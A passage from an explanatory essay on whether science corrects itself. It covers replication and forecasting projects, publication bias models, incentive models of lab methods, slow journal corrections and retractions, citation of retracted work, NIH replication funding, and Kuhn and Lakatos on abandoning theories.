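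A replication repeats a comparison that someone has already made, so it cannot introduce a model that nobody has proposed. A community that mostly repeats experiments may therefore spend a long time on a false model that outperforms the few models it has been compared with. The correlation is weak, though, and real scientists do not propose theories at random.

### Replicating and predicting

Replications are rare because they are expensive. Even with DARPA's money and 865 researchers, SCORE completed them for only 164 of its 3,900 papers, or about 4%. Scientists publish more than 10 million studies and other works a year, according to The New York Times. Findings can also go unchecked for decades. The Times describes an ancient camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which archaeologists discovered in 1976 and dated to about 14,500 years ago, much earlier than any other known evidence of people in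 the Americas. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work. In 2026 that team reported that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this, and it is not yet clear who is right.

DARPA had hoped to avoid much of this expense by predicting which claims would replicate. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* explains that SCORE was meant to produce confidence scores for thousands of claims and to check the scores by replicating about 5% of the claims.

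Two projects asked people to predict whether claims would replicate. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim before giving their estimates. In Replication Markets, participants traded contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, so the price served as a forecast. According to the Center for Open Science, the predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, compared with about half for guessing.

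Those figures use the metric on which each method performed best. An abstract of *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* gives median accuracies of 68% for repliCATS and 73% for Replication Markets, based on 37 replications. With so few replications, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. People can evidently predict to some extent whether a claim will replicate by reading the paper, but they will be wrong about roughly one claim in four.

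SCORE's three automated systems did worse. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, they could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The Center for Open Science later ran a competition for automated methods. No team beat uninformed guessing in the first round, but all 15 did in the second and 8 of 15 did in the third. In the second round, about 78% of the teams' highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of their lowest-rated claims.

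Forecasts this good could help researchers choose which claims to replicate first, but they are a poor substitute for replication, since a third of the lowest-rated claims held up. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that markets could predict the outcomes to some extent, but that running the replications was much more informative.

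## How publication and careers decide which errors are checked

Replications expose many false claims, but scientists seldom run them. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, Ioannidis cites a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900, which found that only about 1% of papers were replications. Of those, 18% repeated the original method, while the rest tested the same idea differently. More than half of the replications included at least one author from the original study.

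Ioannidis sorts published discoveries by whether they are true and what happened when someone tried to replicate them. His rough estimates for psychology in 2012 were:

| | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | Nobody replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is true | Optimal: 1% or less | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Discovery is false | Self-correcting: 1% or less | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

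In a false nonreplication, a small or faulty study discredits a true claim. In a perpetuated fallacy, a replication repeats the original mistake, which can easily happen when researchers test their own theory with their own methods. Ioannidis thought perpetuated fallacies were more common in psychology than successful corrections.

The 53% figure depends on the same assumptions as the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, in which 56% of positive results were false. Ioannidis says the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, depending on the field. It may be even lower, since SCORE's evidence clearly favoured "no effect" in only about a fifth of cases. But even if few discoveries were false, most of the false ones would go unchallenged, because nobody had tried to replicate 96% of all discoveries.

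An ordinary replication would expose many of these fallacies, but psychologists had little reason to run one. Editors and reviewers undervalued replications, and a researcher who refuted someone else's claim could expect "only headaches instead of any credit". Ioannidis also lists small samples, flexible analysis, misreported or invented results, and authors who do not share their data. In medicine, commercial interests add another problem. A company can run an excellent trial that compares its new drug with a weak competitor, and anyone who repeats the trial will also find that the new drug looks good.

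### When negative results stay unpublished

Publication bias is the tendency of authors and journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones. A 2008 review compared 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA with what was later published. Researchers had published 37 of the 38 positive studies. Of the 24 negative studies, they had published three as negative and five as positive.

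In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen and colleagues model how this affects what a community believes. A typical version works like this:

1. Readers start with even odds that a claim is true.
2. Researchers test the claim repeatedly. Each test has a power of 0.8 and a 5% chance of a false positive.
3. They publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones.
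4. Readers update their odds by Bayes's rule after each published result, as if nothing were missing. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16 (0.8 ÷ 0.05), and a negative one divides them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.2).
5. Testing stops when readers are nearly certain. Under a strict standard, they accept the claim as fact above 99.9% and reject it below 0.1%.

Suppose researchers test a useless seed coating 100 times and get 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. If they publish all the positive results but only 5 of the negative ones, the odds that the coating works rise to about 430 to 1 in favour. If they publish 19 negative results along with the 5 positive ones, the odds fall to about 7 million to 1 against.

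Early luck also matters in the model, because readers often decide long before the hundredth trial. If they accept a claim once they are 90% confident in it, a single positive result at the start is enough to convince them. When researchers publish one in five negative results, the first published trial of a useless coating has a 21% chance of being positive.

With these error rates, many false claims are accepted as fact if researchers publish fewer than about 20% to 30% of their negative results. The exact threshold depends on how much evidence readers demand. For the antidepressant studies, the rate was about 13%. True claims are nearly always accepted, whatever the publication rate.

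Demanding more evidence can make readers more confident in a false claim. This happens when researchers publish less than about 9% of their negative results, because the average published test then moves readers towards the claim. If flexible analysis raises the real false positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, that threshold rises to 59%.

In Nissen and colleagues' model, readers never allow for publication bias, and they keep testing a claim until they accept or reject it. In practice, they may lose interest in a false claim instead. Journals may also welcome a negative result once a claim is so well known that contradicting it is surprising. For example, the first papers on whether animals prefer symmetrical mates all reported strong effects, and negative findings appeared later. When Nissen and colleagues changed the model so that negative results became easier to publish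 as confidence in a claim grew, far fewer false claims became accepted facts.

Joost de Winter and Riender Happee defended selective publication, concluding from a simulation that publishing only significant results could give a more accurate estimate of an effect. Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues argued the opposite in their reply, *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing* (2014). Nissen and colleagues point out that de Winter and Happee measured accuracy for a given number of publications, not a given number of experiments. Selective publication might therefore make sense if writing papers cost more than doing research, but experiments usually cost too much to leave their results unpublished.

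### Pooling the published results

Scientists often combine studies of the same question in a meta-analysis, which gives a single estimate of the effect. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016), Romero treats replication followed by meta-analysis as the way these sciences correct themselves. He simulated communities that use it and found that whether their estimates approach the true effect depends on how the community is organised. The estimates do so under ideal conditions, with large studies, unbiased researchers and journals that publish everything, but can fail to when money is short and only some results are published.

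For example, suppose many laboratories each run the bean trial with 36 coated beans and 36 bare ones, and sprouting times again have a standard deviation of 30 hours. If the laboratories publish every result, the pooled estimate of the time saved approaches 0 hours for a useless coating and 12 hours for one that saves 12.

Now suppose they publish a trial only if the coated beans sprout significantly sooner, which requires a lead of about 14 hours in trials this small. The average published lead is then about 17 hours for the useless coating and 19 hours for the one that works, so readers can hardly tell the two coatings apart. More trials of the same kind would make readers more certain of the wrong figure.

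Larger trials would help. With 200 beans in each group, the published averages would be about 7 and 12 hours. But the laboratories could lower the useless coating's average even more, from 17 hours to 2, by publishing one in five of their non-significant small trials. Publishing significant results in both directions would also work, because trials that wrongly favoured the bare beans would cancel out those that wrongly favoured the coated ones.

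Romero concludes that self-correction depends on how statistical methods interact with a community's social structure, and that flawed methods alone cannot explain psychology's replication problems. The bean example supports this, since the laboratories use the same significance test whether the pooled estimate is right or wrong. But publishing every result would not help if all the trials shared a hidden flaw such as the heating pipe.

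### How poor methods spread without cheating

In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned his colleagues that their studies had too little statistical power. They cited him often but did not change much. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of research published from 1960 to 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. The average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, and it did not improve over the period.

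Smaldino and McElreath think misunderstanding cannot fully explain why scientists keep running small studies. Small studies are cheap, and a laboratory that runs many of them can publish more. Its students then get more of the jobs and take its methods with them. Competition for those jobs has also grown. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013.

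Their model has four main rules:

1. A hundred laboratories test new hypotheses, a tenth of which are true, with a power of 0.8.
2. Each laboratory has a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work.
3. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
4. At each step an old laboratory closes. Ten others are candidates to replace it, and the one with the most credit founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with occasional small random changes.

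The model's laboratories start with an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. By the model's formulas, a laboratory with an effort of 1 would get positive results for two-thirds of the false hypotheses it tested. It would publish nearly nine times as many papers as a laboratory at the starting level, and 88% of its discoveries would be false, compared with 36%. Effort collapses over many generations, even though no laboratory in the model cheats or tries to publish more.

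Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each one earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained. The laboratories' effort still collapsed. Fixing replications at 50% of all studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

In a model of competing laboratories, careful ones can receive more credit on average than careless ones if replication is common enough. But a few careless laboratories still end up with the most credit because, by luck, nobody checks their false findings. New laboratories in the model tend to inherit the methods of the top performers, so careless methods spread.

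The result seems to depend most on the assumption that new laboratories descend from the most successful ones. If they descended from typical ones, heavy replication might protect careful methods. Laboratories in the model also choose findings to replicate at random, whereas real scientists can concentrate on the suspicious ones. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) presents a later model in which laboratories can also put effort into theory. This helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and careful methods can then survive.

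Smaldino and McElreath don't claim that all science is deteriorating. Hiring committees also consider the importance and quality of a candidate's work, which in some fields may offset the pressure to publish. The long record of low statistical power fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that most researchers cannot afford large studies.

### Whether competition can do the checking

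Ambition can also help to correct errors, since a scientist may make her name by refuting a rival's famous claim. This works best when refuting the claim takes little work. Ioannidis notes that in genetics, where researchers could quickly check a reported link between a gene and a disease, refutations of prominent claims were attractive to publish. He suspects that most psychology experiments take too much work for this.

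The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the desire for credit can also lead scientists to divide their work sensibly. Suppose 12 researchers can each pursue either a popular theory with a 60% chance of success or an unpopular one with a 30% chance, and those who back a successful theory share the credit equally. If they cared only about backing the better theory, all 12 might choose the popular one. Each would have an expected share of 0.6 ÷ 12, or 0.05, while anyone who switched to the unpopular theory alone would expect 0.3. If they want credit, they will keep switching until about eight are working on the popular theory and four on the other, so both get explored.

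The priority rule gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first scientist to make it. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that this suits society, which gains little when someone makes the same discovery again.

These are good arguments that ambition can lead scientists to explore neglected theories, but they are less convincing for replication. Strevens's reasoning assumes that the first discovery is correct. If it might be wrong, a second study is very valuable, but under a strict priority rule the scientists who ran it would get almost no credit. Romero therefore includes the priority rule among the conditions that affect self-correction, and proposes dividing the labour of replication as well.

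Scientists may also discover that a claim is false when they try to use it. The drug company Amgen checked 53 breakthrough papers on cancer and blood diseases before investing in projects based on them, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Only six held up, although Amgen's scientists sometimes worked alongside the original researchers.

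Amgen had a strong incentive to find errors in published research, because it would have lost money on a drug that relied on a false claim. But when its scientists described their attempts to reproduce published findings in 2012, they did not identify the papers whose findings they could not reproduce, so other laboratories could go on relying on them. Claims that nobody needs to build on may never be tested this way.

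### Longino's conditions for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino also thinks that communities can correct the biases of their members, but only if criticism can change what people believe. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she set out four conditions:

- Scientists have recognised places to publish criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- The community responds to criticism by changing its beliefs when the criticism warrants it.
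- Critics and those they criticise share some standards that both can appeal to.
- Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody's status settles an argument.

A well-known case in psychology did not meet the first condition. In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published experiments in which students seemed to predict the output of a random number generator. Other researchers repeated some of the experiments and found no such effect, but the journal rejected their paper because it did not publish replications of studies it had published. Smaldino and McElreath report that the journal later changed this policy.

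The fourth condition matters most for finding blind spots, because someone with different training or experience may question an assumption that everyone else shares. Communities that silence such people are likely to leave their mistakes uncorrected.

A community can formally meet Longino's demanding conditions without producing much criticism. Several publishers have started journals or collections for negative results, which gives critics somewhere to publish. But as Nissen and colleagues observe, researchers won't spend much time writing up such results if they get little credit for them.

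### Paying for replication

Funders could supply some of the missing reward for replication. About ten years ago, the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Registered reports address publication bias more directly.

Funders have reasons not to look for failures. In *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a Polish physicist describes asking funding agencies how many of their projects had failed. They answered "none" or said they did not provide such information. A researcher wants the next grant, her university wants the prestige, and the agency wants to show that it spent public money well, so all three benefit from calling a project a success.

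The largest recent effort is at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's biggest funder of medical research. In August 2025 it published *Leading in Gold Standard Science*, its plan for carrying out that year's executive order. In the plan, NIH defines "reproducibility" as the ability of independent researchers to confirm or refute a hypothesis by several methods. The SCORE researchers use the word differently. In September 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, promised to reward scientists who focus their careers on replication (Osman 2025, *NIH To Reward Scientists For Replication Studies, Data-Sharing*).

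In January 2026 NIH staff proposed a programme called R3PEATS, acknowledging in their original proposal that direct replication remained limited. Aaron Brown, a critic of the programme, writes in *Reason* that it would have set up three to five centres to repeat studies chosen by a committee. NIH's Council of Councils, an advisory body made up largely of NIH-funded researchers, objected. Members worried that a small group would decide what to replicate, that the centres might "re-adjudicate established science", and that they could discourage innovative research.

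NIH's revised proposal, *R3PEATS* (2026), instead describes the council as enthusiastic about the programme but wanting more detail, better incentives and a larger role for individual laboratories. The two accounts could both be true, since council members could have liked the aim but disliked the centres.

The version NIH announced in September 2026 will cost $174 million over five years. Brown lists the main items as $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", $44.75 million for networks and community, $42.4 million for "grassroots rigor projects" and $38.25 million for awards to "rigor scholars". None of the money is set aside for replicating published findings. Earlier projects spent about $50,000 per replication, so Brown estimates that the same budget could have paid for a few thousand replications.

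Brown's conclusion that the plan "will not check anything" is probably too strong. Triangulation usually means studying a question with several methods that have different weaknesses, which can expose a blind spot that a direct replication would repeat. But when different methods disagree, it is harder to tell which study was wrong. Brown is right that a direct replication is a better test of a particular published result.

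The council reasonably worried about a small group choosing the studies, but NIH could have chosen them at random instead. The objection to re-examining established science is much weaker, because false claims most need correcting once they have become established.

Ioannidis warned in 2012 that reforms can have side effects. Leaving replications to students, for instance, may suggest that replication isn't work for serious scientists, and authors may learn to satisfy a reporting checklist without improving the study. He still expected the reforms then under discussion to do more good than harm.

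NIH has also begun to look at how it judges scientists. In May 2026 it awarded prizes for replication ideas and for exemplary replication work. In June, its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) invited suggestions for new measures of success and conceded that the current ones rely heavily on publication counts and citations. NIH has only asked for comments so far, but if Smaldino and McElreath are right, changing those measures would do more for careful research than paying for replications.

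## Whether the published record gets corrected

Suppose a rival finally discovers the heating pipe under the bean researcher's trays. The original paper is still on the journal's website, where growers can read that the coating works. To change that, the rival usually has to go through these steps:

1. She writes to the journal's editor and explains the error.
2. The editor decides whether the complaint is credible and asks the authors to reply.
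3. If the reply is unsatisfactory, or the editor suspects fraud, the editor may ask the authors' university to investigate.
4. The journal publishes a notice, or decides not to.

The mildest notice is a correction, which repairs a mistake but normally leaves the main conclusion unchanged. An expression of concern warns readers about a serious problem that the journal has not yet resolved. A retraction withdraws the paper because its findings are unreliable, although the text usually stays online, marked as retracted. Retraction does not have to mean misconduct, and the bean paper might deserve one even though its author was honest.

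### Trying to get an error fixed

In 2014 the American obesity researcher David Allison read a paper on fast food and children's weight whose mathematical model exaggerated the effects more than tenfold. He and others wrote to the journal, and some months later they learned that the authors had decided to retract it.

Later attempts at correction rarely went so well. In *A tragedy of errors* (2016), Allison and colleagues describe spending 18 months trying to get more than 25 serious errors corrected. They identified at least a dozen more, then stopped because the work took too much of their time. They found most of the errors just by reading the papers. Some results were impossible, such as p-values greater than 1, or a change of about 7 centimetres in adults' average height over eight weeks.

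A subtler mistake appeared in at least six articles. The researchers compared each group with its own starting point, found a significant change in one group but not the other, and concluded that the groups differed. Suppose two diets work equally well, and each trial group has a 50% chance of showing significant weight loss. The chance that exactly one group shows it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, so researchers who reason this way would wrongly report a difference half the time, instead of the 5% of the time that readers expect.

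Such errors are easy to demonstrate, but the journals were still slow to act. In one case Allison and colleagues reanalysed the original data and sent in a letter within two weeks. The journal took 11 months to accept the letter and decide to retract the paper, and had published neither the letter nor the retraction when they wrote their account. In another case a statistical review commissioned by the journal confirmed the error, but the authors refused to retract. The journal posted the criticism and the authors' response, and left the paper in place.

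Critics also often had to guess whom to write to. Some authors sent summaries of their calculations when asked for raw data. At two journals from one publisher, the fees for publishing a letter that pointed out an error were $1,716 and about $2,100. Another publisher's policy was to charge authors $10,000 for withdrawing their own paper. Contacting the authors first as a courtesy could add months to the process.

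Allison and colleagues picked papers that caught their eye, so their experience may not be typical. A more systematic project, led by the physician Ben Goldacre, looked at every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks and compared the outcomes reported with those the researchers had promised to measure. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) sent the journals letters about 58 misreported trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. This supports the complaint that journals resist correction, even where checking requires little more than comparing two lists.

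Older figures look better. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* (Margalida and Colomer, 2016) found that corrections published from 1993 to 2014 took 136 days at *Science*, 232 at *PNAS* and 233 at *Nature*. But these figures cover only published corrections, so they leave out complaints that editors ignored. Many corrections also concern minor matters such as authors' details.

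Journals could let critics reply openly to a paper in the same journal without waiting for the editor's verdict. Brewin (2023) writes in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique* that this is well established in medicine and the life sciences but rare in psychology. Comments on separate websites are easier to post, but Allison and colleagues found that journals seldom link to them prominently, so readers may never see them.

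### Authors who doubt their own findings

Correcting the record would be much easier if authors reported their own mistakes. They know which analyses they tried and which participants they left out, which an outsider may need months to reconstruct. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney did so, stating publicly that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to report.

Carney's statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers. Authors had to take responsibility for the error, so failed replications by other people were not enough. The project's website had about 4,700 page views, but the organisers received only 13 statements.

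In one of these, Christopher Chabris describes a 1992 study of chess masters in which he and his co-author tried several rules for excluding outliers and chose an uncommon one that favoured their hypothesis. In another, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine say that a colleague who wanted to use their data in a statistics workshop noticed a problem with their model. Jones and DeBruine checked it over a couple of days, found that their key result was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

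The organisers also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure. Those who had lost confidence then described the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases, roughly 24 out of 139, were on the public record. In those cases, the authors had usually announced their doubts somewhere unconnected to the original article, such as a conference talk.

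The most common reason for losing confidence was a questionable research practice, such as selective reporting, which 52% admitted. Researchers who kept quiet most often did so because they did not feel sure enough (68%). Other reasons were thinking the finding too obscure to matter (46%), not wanting to hurt their co-authors (33%) and worrying about how people would react (24%).

The organisers recruited mainly through social media and mailing lists, many of them for psychologists, so 44% is a poor estimate for scientists in general. People who already doubted their work may have been more likely to answer. The 17% could also be too high, since people willing to fill in such a survey are probably more open about their mistakes than most. A better sample probably wouldn't show that most scientists publicly disown findings they no longer believe.

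Many scientists associate retraction with fraud, partly because misconduct is the most common reason for it. Rohrer and colleagues suggest a separate label for papers that honest authors withdraw themselves. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), an American non-profit, has tried a reward instead, the Ctrl-Z Award. One of its first two winners found errors in a paper while she was a doctoral student. A prize may make self-correction more respectable, but it reaches very few people.

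### Whether readers notice

A published refutation does not help much if nobody reads it. Several studies have counted citations of the original paper before and after a replication failed, to test whether other researchers noticed the failure.

*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (Paul von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 that the large replication project of 2015 had tried to replicate. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, and the reduction was not statistically different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication.

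Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, drew on three projects that had repeated 100 studies in psychology, 18 in economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. About the failed findings, 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure to replicate.

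For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Tom Hardwicke and colleagues read articles citing four well-known psychology findings that replications in many laboratories had contradicted. One was the claim that people find cartoons funnier when they hold a pen in their teeth, which forces them to smile. After the replications, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited the original did not mention the replication. Of the articles that cited both and still favoured the original, about half gave a reason for defending it.

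All three studies found that failed replications have little effect on citations. Hardwicke and colleagues saw a small shift in opinion, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no change in the citation gap. Both findings could be right, because citation totals count critical and favorable citations equally. Two features of von Hippel's study help explain the gap between 3% and 12%. His figure includes studies that replicated successfully, which authors had less need to qualify. The replications he studied also all appeared in one paper about 100 studies, where a reader interested in a single finding could easily miss the result.

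Papers that failed to replicate were already cited more than others before anyone had tried to replicate them, so the failed replications cannot have caused the extra citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers are less strict with interesting results, and such results would also attract more citations. This is plausible, but their data do not test it directly.

Retraction ought to have a stronger effect, because it is an official verdict attached to the paper. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in biomedicine. Only 722 (5.4%) of the 13,252 passages citing these papers after retraction acknowledged the retraction. They also found that authors cited the papers in much the same way before and after retraction. Citations declined as the papers aged, as they do for most papers.

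Scientists can cite a retracted paper without believing it, so none of this shows that they believe 95% of retracted findings. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) describes a survey in which authors assessed 17,154 citations from their own work and reported that 54% of the cited papers had had little or no influence on them. Authors often cite a paper to show that a topic exists, and some copy references from other papers without reading the cited work. Two meta-analyses estimate the share of inaccurate citations, one at 14.5% and the other at 25.4%. An author may also have read a paper years before its retraction, and researchers who drop a discredited idea without saying so leave no citation to count.

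The passages Hsiao and Schneider collected are still good evidence that retraction notices do not reach people, because authors who knew that a source had been retracted would have an obvious reason to say so or to leave it out. Rohrer and colleagues describe a journalist who cited a finding in a German weekly newspaper in 2018 without knowing that the researchers had since corrected it. After she was told, she published her own correction within a month of the article.

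### Arsenic in the DNA

In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues claimed in *Science* that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could build its DNA with arsenic in place of phosphorus. They had grown it in a solution with plenty of arsenic and no added phosphorus. Every known organism needs phosphorus, so such a finding would have changed ideas about where life can exist.

The microbiologist Rosemary Redfield criticised the paper on her blog within days, and *Science* printed eight critical comments alongside it in 2011. Critics pointed out that the salts in the solution contained traces of phosphate, possibly enough for the bacterium to live on. In 2012 two groups reported their own tests. Redfield's group purified the bacterium's DNA and found no detectable arsenic bound into it. The other group found that the bacterium tolerated arsenic extremely well but still needed phosphorus.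 It grew with 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre but not with less than 0.3, however much arsenic it had.

*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, 13 years after these results. The journal's editor, Holden Thorp, said that editors now retract papers more readily, including when the experiments do not support the main conclusions. He did not allege fraud. The authors objected, standing by their data and arguing that a dispute over how to interpret evidence is a normal part of science, not a ground for retraction.

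Most specialists were sceptical almost at once, and few had any reason to accept the claim after 2012, but the published record was slow to change. The retraction was mainly useful to people outside the field, such as a student who finds the paper but not the replies. The authors' objection has some force, because retracting every paper whose conclusion turned out to be false would mean withdrawing much of the history of science. But contaminated materials are a defect in the experiment itself, so this paper is a better candidate for retraction than most.

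### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper on 16 new effects in social and behavioural science, which four laboratories had discovered using large samples and plans registered in advance. When all four laboratories tried to replicate each effect, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 49% of papers in SCORE. John Protzko and his co-authors, who included Nosek, attributed the high rate to their rigorous methods.

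Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that the paper wrongly described all its analyses as registered in advance. The researchers had not registered the ones behind the main claim about replicability. The project also had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods, so it could not show that rigour had caused the high replication rate. The journal investigated, upheld the concerns about registration and reporting, and retracted the paper in September 2024. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about registration but disputed the other concerns.

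This time the record changed in ten months. It is harder to say whether people still believe that rigorous methods make findings easier to replicate, or whether they should. The retraction removed one piece of evidence for this belief but did not show that it is false. Anyone who held it because large samples detect real effects more reliably still has that reason.

### How many papers journals retract

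The best-known database of retractions, run by the news site Retraction Watch, held more than 63,000 retractions in February 2026, according to the site's *Weekend reads* (2026). A Spanish database with more sources lists over 130,000 publications retracted or withdrawn since 2000, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*.

Much of the total comes from a few large clean-ups. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted those 119 papers in October, during an investigation into suspected paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. The retraction rate therefore depends heavily on which publishers have started investigating.

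The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* shows that the annual retraction rate in biomedicine has climbed since 2005 but remained below 1% of published articles. Better detection probably explains some of the rise, since software can now compare images and text across many papers. The rate leaves out papers with serious errors that nobody has noticed or reported, so a low rate offers little assurance that the published record is sound.

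Journals may also not handle a problem well once it is found. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* suggests that some editors may have worked with the authors they are supposed to investigate, or taken bribes from paper mills.

### The National Academies report

*Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, a November 2026 report from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed ways to speed up correction. The cell biologist Randy Schekman chaired the committee behind the report, and Thorp and Schneider were members.

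The committee's main proposal about responsibility is that editors should decide whether a paper is reliable, and the authors' institution should decide whether anyone committed misconduct, according to the summary in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*. Journals and universities often mix these two questions. Separating them makes sense because proving intent can take years, and readers only need to know whether they can trust the result. The bean paper's editor would not have to establish whether its author knew about the pipe.

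The committee also wants journals to acknowledge complaints, publish interim notices while they investigate, and make every notice free to read and easy for databases to find. Wen (2026), in *NASEM Urges Academic Journals to Correct Errors Faster*, reports that the committee recommends finishing most reviews of single papers within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, currently asks only for a timely response. Allison and colleagues waited 11 months for one decision, nearly twice the recommended six months.

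The Academies had planned to release the report on 19 November but postponed it because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. Blizovsky (2026), in *The US Academies*, writes that the journal *Science* had spotted references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) says that the cited works were real and relevant. Staff had added references after peer review, and nobody had done a final check of them. The Academies verified every citation and set a new release date of 24 November, and Retraction Watch confirmed that week that the corrected report was out.

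They did this in five days, but names are easy to check and the delay was embarrassing. A journal facing a disputed analysis and an uncooperative author has a harder job and less reason to hurry. C. K. Gunsalus, an expert on research ethics quoted by Wen, called the deadlines sensible but warned that some of the other recommendations repeat familiar ideals that are hard to enforce, such as asking researchers to stay responsible for their work after publication.

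Nobody knows how long journals take to act on a complaint, because they seldom disclose when they first heard of a problem. Retractions come about 2.4 years after publication, but that includes the time before anyone noticed the error. The committee wants journals to publish the date on which they learned of it. This would be easy to do and would let outsiders see which journals meet the 12-week target.

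## How theories are abandoned and how long it takes

Scientists abandon a theory by ceasing to use it, since nobody has the authority to retract it as an editor can retract a paper. Abandoning a theory may take decades, and philosophers disagree about when scientists should do it.

### Kuhn and Lakatos on giving up

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He thought scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories and methods that they do not try to refute. They expect some results not to fit it. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, takes its title from a joke Kuhn liked, a supposed law that "no experiment gives quite the expected numerical result". The gap scientists tolerate between theory and measurement depends on the field. Kuhn noted that spectroscopists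 expected a wavelength to agree with theory to six or eight digits, while theorists of stellar brightness were often content to be within a factor of ten.

Most of these gaps close when someone improves the instrument or the calculation. But if serious anomalies remain unexplained and accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and begin to consider rivals. Even then, they don't abandon it until they have a replacement. Kuhn also thought that the two sides may disagree about which problems matter and may use the same words with different meanings, so no single test is certain to convince both.

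Lakatos complained that this left the outcome to "mob psychology". In 1970 he proposed that scientists should judge a whole research programme, a series of theories built around a core that its supporters protect. Newton's followers, for example, protected his laws of motion and gravitation by changing the auxiliary assumptions around them. A programme is progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its changes only explain away known results. By this standard, Newton's programme was progressive when it led astronomers to Neptune, but it gained nothing from predicting Vulcan, a planet that was never found.

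Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, objected that this standard has no practical force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover later, so its supporters can always ask for more time. Lakatos's own example of William Prout supports this objection. In 1815 Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, did not fit. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purer samples gave the same figure. About a century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37.

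Lakatos answered that he was not telling scientists when to abandon a research programme. He thought they could reasonably stay with a losing one, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. He added that journals could reject their papers and funders could refuse them money.

Feyerabend was right that Lakatos's account sets no deadline for abandoning a research programme, and I don't think anyone could set a good one, because nobody knows in advance which programmes will recover. The account still makes sense for a community, which loses little if a few people keep working on an unpopular idea while the rest move on. But Lakatos also advised journals and funders to reject such work, which undermines his account, since those few people could hardly continue without money or anywhere to publish.

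### Three slow corrections

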